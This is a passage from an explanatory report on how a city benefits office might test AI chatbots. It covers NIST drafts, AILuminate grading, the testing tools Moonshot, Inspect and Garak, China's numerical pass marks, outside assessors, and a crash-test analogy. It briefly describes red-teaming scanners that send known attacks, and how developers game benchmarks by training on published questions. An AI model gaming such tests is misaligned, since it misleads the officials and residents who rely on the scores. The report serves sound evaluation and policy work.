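People have also questioned how open the process is. In November 2026, the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC reply by pointing to the companies, academics and campaign groups on their committee, which they call the widest participation yet in European AI standards. Openness matters because a standard on accuracy could in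 practice decide what "appropriate" accuracy means for an applicant, and most claimants' groups, unlike large companies, can't pay an expert to attend meetings for years.

### Guidance on how to test

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective but recommends them for organisations short of time or expertise. The consultation closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

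The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has since built on the draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It advises them to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, read some of the questions themselves, and check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For Version A, evaluators might measure politeness because nobody has written down the correct deadlines.

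The guidance is most useful on how to compare systems fairly. Evaluators should mark every system by the same rules, but they can use different prompts, because a model may do badly with instructions written for another. If the city compares two bids, it should let each firm write its own system prompt, send both chatbots the same residents' questions, and mark the replies by the same rules.

The guidance leaves out much of the work the benefits office would have to do to decide on a release: writing new tests, interpreting the results, red teaming, and measuring how likely a system is to behave in a certain way.

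NIST took a different approach in August 2026 with a second draft, AI 200-2, which helps organisations design their own assessments of AI systems in use. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a four-stage method that produces "events" and "tools" to supply data on what an organisation wants to measure. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) For Version B, the office might want to measure accuracy and over-reliance. An event might be an afternoon in which officials decide 100 old claims, half of them with the application's recommendation, and the tools might be a log of their decisions and a questionnaire.

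ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the US national standards organisation, contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". Because the framework is flexible, two cities could follow it faithfully and produce results that nobody can compare. Comments closed on 6 October, and the framework was still a draft at NIST's last announcement about it.

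A third draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), may eventually help with Version B. (SI apparently stands for superintelligence.) Its consultation opened in November and runs until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies measure how much a system improves people's ability to do a task compared with their usual methods. Comparing officials who see Version B's recommendation with officials who don't would be an uplift study.

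### Shared benchmarks

AILuminate is probably the closest thing to a common safety test for chatbots. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released version 1.0 in December 2024. The test covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, weapons, hate, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons wrote 12,000 practice prompts that developers can see and another 12,000 that it keeps private for official tests. Automated evaluators flag replies that break the benchmark's rules, and MLCommons compares the share of flagged replies with the share from a reference system built from small, openly available models.

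| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than about 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than three times the reference system's share |

Grading against a reference system should keep grades roughly comparable if MLCommons replaces its prompts with harder ones, because the reference system will also do worse. It also avoids having to set one limit on bad replies for all chatbots, which nobody knows how to do.

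The drawback is that most of the grades compare a chatbot with a reference system instead of measuring its risk directly. Only the top grade has a fixed limit. If the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its replies, a chatbot that breaks them in 2.8% is "good" and one that breaks them in 0.9% is "very good". If MLCommons chose a better reference system with a rate of 1%, the same two chatbots would drop to "fair" and "good", although neither had become less safe.

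AILuminate includes specialised advice as a hazard, but the city can't use it to check whether Version A's advice about rent support is correct. A high grade is a reason to shortlist a model, though the software firm still has to test the finished application.

NIST is building its own shared test, the AI Technology Evaluation. It grades models on data their developers haven't seen, according to Kelley's July report, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Entry is voluntary. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme began with only a few outside models and tasks and will grow in four phases. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results. Hidden questions make cheating harder, but the programme still tests models, so a good result would have the same limits as a good AILuminate grade.

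### Software that runs the tests

A team that knows what it wants to test doesn't have to write all the testing software itself. The three tools below are free and open source, and each can test a complete application with some extra code.

| Tool | Maker | How it works | What the benefits office must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Runs benchmarks and helps people carry out red teaming from one interface | Questions about benefits, and a threshold |
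| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Runs tests that a developer builds from a set of questions, a series of steps for getting each answer, and a scoring rule; logs the exchanges | All three parts, for any test of the city's own rules |
| Garak | Nvidia | Sends known attacks and uses "detectors" to decide whether each one worked | Ordinary questions, and a check on the detectors |

Moonshot and Inspect come with many public benchmarks installed, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends as a starting point. Garak is narrower because Leon Derczynski, who also led the work on Risk Cards, created it as a security scanner. It is good at checking whether a known attack still works, but it is not useful for testing how an application answers a question about deadlines.

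None of these programs can rescue a test whose reference answers are out of date.

There is little research on whether different tools reach the same verdict on the same application. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues compared four open-source scanners, including Garak, and found serious problems with how reliably they recognised successful attacks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three safety classifiers on identical replies and found only moderate agreement. This evidence is too weak to support a precise estimate, but it makes the second bidder's 98% hard to interpret.

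The tools disagree partly because they send different prompts and count different things as failures. One of Garak's detectors looks for common refusal phrases and treats a reply without them as a possible breach. If a prankster asks Version A how to pick a lock and it replies, "Our leaflets only cover benefits", such a detector could record a successful attack. Another tool might pass the same reply because it contains nothing harmful.

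The city should therefore ask any bidder to provide the testing tool's version and settings, the list of attacks, and the application's replies. Running a second tool takes little extra work, and caseworkers could then read the replies that the two tools rate differently. They should also read some that the tools rate the same, in case both are wrong.

### China's fixed pass marks

Unlike the other standards, China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures below come from an English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

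| Part of the test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce unsafe content | A bank of 2,000, covering 31 risks; people check the replies to at least 1,000, and software does the same | At least 90% acceptable in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500; at least 300 used | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500; at least 300 used | No more than 5% refused |

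The assessor should update all three banks at least once a month. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, while the sizes of the banks and the limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods. Under the rules for training data, a provider may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" content.

The standard is formally voluntary, since GB/T marks a recommended standard. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, though, require public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The standard is aimed mainly at these services and supports the filing process, so companies have a strong reason to meet its numerical requirements if they want their filings to succeed. But the Georgetown University centre that published the translation doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures,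 given how fast Chinese companies compete and update their models.

The standard has some good ideas that other testers could copy. A chatbot can't pass by refusing everything, because the standard limits unnecessary refusals on the third set of questions. People have to check a sample in addition to the checks done by software. Monthly updates make it harder to train a model on the answers.

A pass shows less than it appears to, though, because the standard fixes the size and topics of the question bank but not the difficulty of the questions. Whoever carries out the assessment builds the bank, so two services could follow the same procedure and both score 93% on tests of very different difficulty, which means their scores are not comparable.

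The average can also hide a serious failure. The standard sets a minimum of 20 questions for each of the two risks that concern privacy and personal information, so as few as 40 questions out of 2,000 could cover them. A model that exposed personal data in response to all 40 and did well on the rest would score about 98% and pass, because the standard has no separate requirement that would fail it. Like Litmus's 95%, the pass mark also leaves no margin for chance. An assessor would need a score of about 91.6% on 1,000 questions to be 95% confident that the true score is above 90%.

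The test also covers only the model's output before a filter or any other program changes it, so it wouldn't detect a filter that replaces this year's income limit with last year's. The standard requires measures to improve accuracy but doesn't set a general accuracy rate, though grossly inaccurate content counts as a failure in sensitive services such as medical information.

A benefits office in any country would recognise many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. In its introduction to an earlier version, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the same Georgetown centre noted that some of the risks were specific to China's censored internet. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well a model follows political rules.

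Finally, the standard covers services to the public, so it would apply more readily to something like Version A than to Version B, which only officials use. EU law instead puts most of its duties on Version B. Governments that want safe AI may therefore disagree about which applications need the test.

### Letting somebody else do the testing

A firm that tests its own chatbot can choose easy questions, pick a lenient judge or stop testing when the results look good. An outside assessor has less reason to do so, but one who is paid by the firm and hopes for more work may be reluctant to fail the chatbot. The city could reduce that problem by choosing and paying the assessor itself.

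Outside testing is growing, but the law rarely requires it. The AI Act leaves the provider of a benefits tool to assess its own system. Singapore's testing pilot was voluntary, and so is NIST's new evaluation programme.

Assessors also need a standard to assess against. An accountant can audit a company's books because detailed rules define what counts as income. Someone asked to certify that Version A is "safe" has no equivalent rules, so they would have to invent a pass mark, and another assessor might choose a different one.

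Assessors can still check a narrower claim. Suppose the firm says that its chatbot answered 3,000 different appeals questions without giving a wrong deadline. An assessor could confirm that the questions were different, have a caseworker re-mark a sample of the answers, and try 300 new questions that the firm had never seen. Caseworkers from a neighbouring city could write those questions if both cities have the same rules. The assessor would need access to the release version and its documents, and the city should secure that access in the contract.

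### The case for a common test

A common test would help the city choose between its two bidders. Both chatbots would get the same questions and be marked the same way, so the city wouldn't have to work out whether 98% on one tool is better than 95% on another. Small cities would gain the most, because they are the least able to write thousands of questions themselves. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, lists comparable measurement and help for organisations with few resources among the intended benefits of AI standards.

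An agreed standard for accuracy would give companies legal certainty, because they would know before launch what a regulator will accept. At present, each company has to choose its own minimum accuracy without knowing whether the regulator will accept it. If the agreed minimum is too low, however, applicants may find it harder to challenge a decision.

Accountability is perhaps the strongest argument for a common test. New York's technology office and the city's auditors disagreed on how often the same chatbot was right, partly because they divided by different totals. With a fixed way of counting, the office would have had to explain its result rather than how it had calculated it. Civil rights groups have backed work of this kind. In a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they praised NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible,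 and asked it to strengthen and expand the work.

### The case against it

The usual objection to a common test is that applications differ too much. IMDA made this point about thresholds, and industry groups make it about methods too. TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, welcomed NIST's plan for a general framework that would let companies design suitable tests, and preferred this to compulsory methods. TechNet has an interest in the outcome, because its members include companies that would have to take any compulsory test, but that doesn't make it wrong. A test that suited both a benefits chatbot and a hospital assistant would have to leave out appeal deadlines and drug doses, where errors are most likely to hurt somebody.

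This is a good argument against one test for everything, but a much weaker one against a shared test for one kind of use. If 500 cities in a country run chatbots that explain the same national benefits, their residents need the same correct answers, and writing 500 separate sets of questions would mostly waste caseworkers' time. Each city would only have to add questions about its local rules.

Another objection to a common test is that it is too early for one. In 2025, NIST outlined a proposed international standard on testing AI and decided against detailed rules about methods because the methods were changing quickly. A standard can take years to write and longer to replace. If a committee had set the rules in 2023, cities might now be testing single replies from a chatbot even though their applications fetch records and take ten steps at a time.

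But as models change, an assessor will still need to know how many questions the firm asked, how it chose them, which version it tested, who marked the answers and how often the marker was wrong. A standard form for reporting these facts would therefore remain useful, even if nobody could agree on a threshold.

Critics also expect companies to game any fixed test. A developer can train a model on the published questions, either deliberately or by accident when it copies a website that contains them. This raises the score without changing the answers residents get. Private questions, like those in AILuminate, help, but somebody has to write new ones and keep them secret, and the public has to trust a test it can't inspect.

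Without a common test, a firm can also game its results by trying several combinations of tool, attacks and judge and sending the city the most flattering report. Firms can game a fixed test too, but outsiders have a chance of noticing because every firm takes the same one.

Both sides have little evidence about what standards achieve. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards promote innovation and trust. According to a NIST plan that Lane quotes, few projects on the main international AI committee had dealt with measurement, and none had dealt with monitoring how deployed systems affect society. Lane also points out that governments can use technical standards to keep out foreign competitors.

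### How crash tests became useful

Cars have had common safety tests for decades, and researchers know a good deal about how well those tests work. In 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began crashing cars into a barrier so that 40% of the car's front hit it. It later compared its ratings with real accidents and found that, in frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated "good" were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor".

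Manufacturers had learned to pass that test, and in 2012 the institute introduced a harder one, in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Three of the first 11 luxury cars it tested were rated "good" or "acceptable". Manufacturers then strengthened their designs, but the new test only measured protection on the driver's side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there, so the institute added a passenger-side test.

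Companies did design their products to do well on the test, as critics of common AI tests fear, but the tests were still useful because the institute kept looking for what the old test missed and was willing to lower some good scores. An AI test whose owner never changed the questions would probably become useless much faster.

Crash testers had some advantages that AI testers lack. People are injured in similar ways in any car, so one dummy can represent drivers in thousands of car models, while a benefits claimant and a hospital patient need different things from a chatbot. A language model, unlike a car's frame, may also change after the test, so any certificate for an application should expire when the model or its instructions change.

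The biggest difference is that police count road deaths, so the institute could check its ratings against them, while there is no such record of families who lost a month's rent because of a chatbot. If benefits offices pooled what people who appeal late tell them about where they found the deadline, researchers could find out whether the chatbots with the best test scores cause fewer missed appeals.
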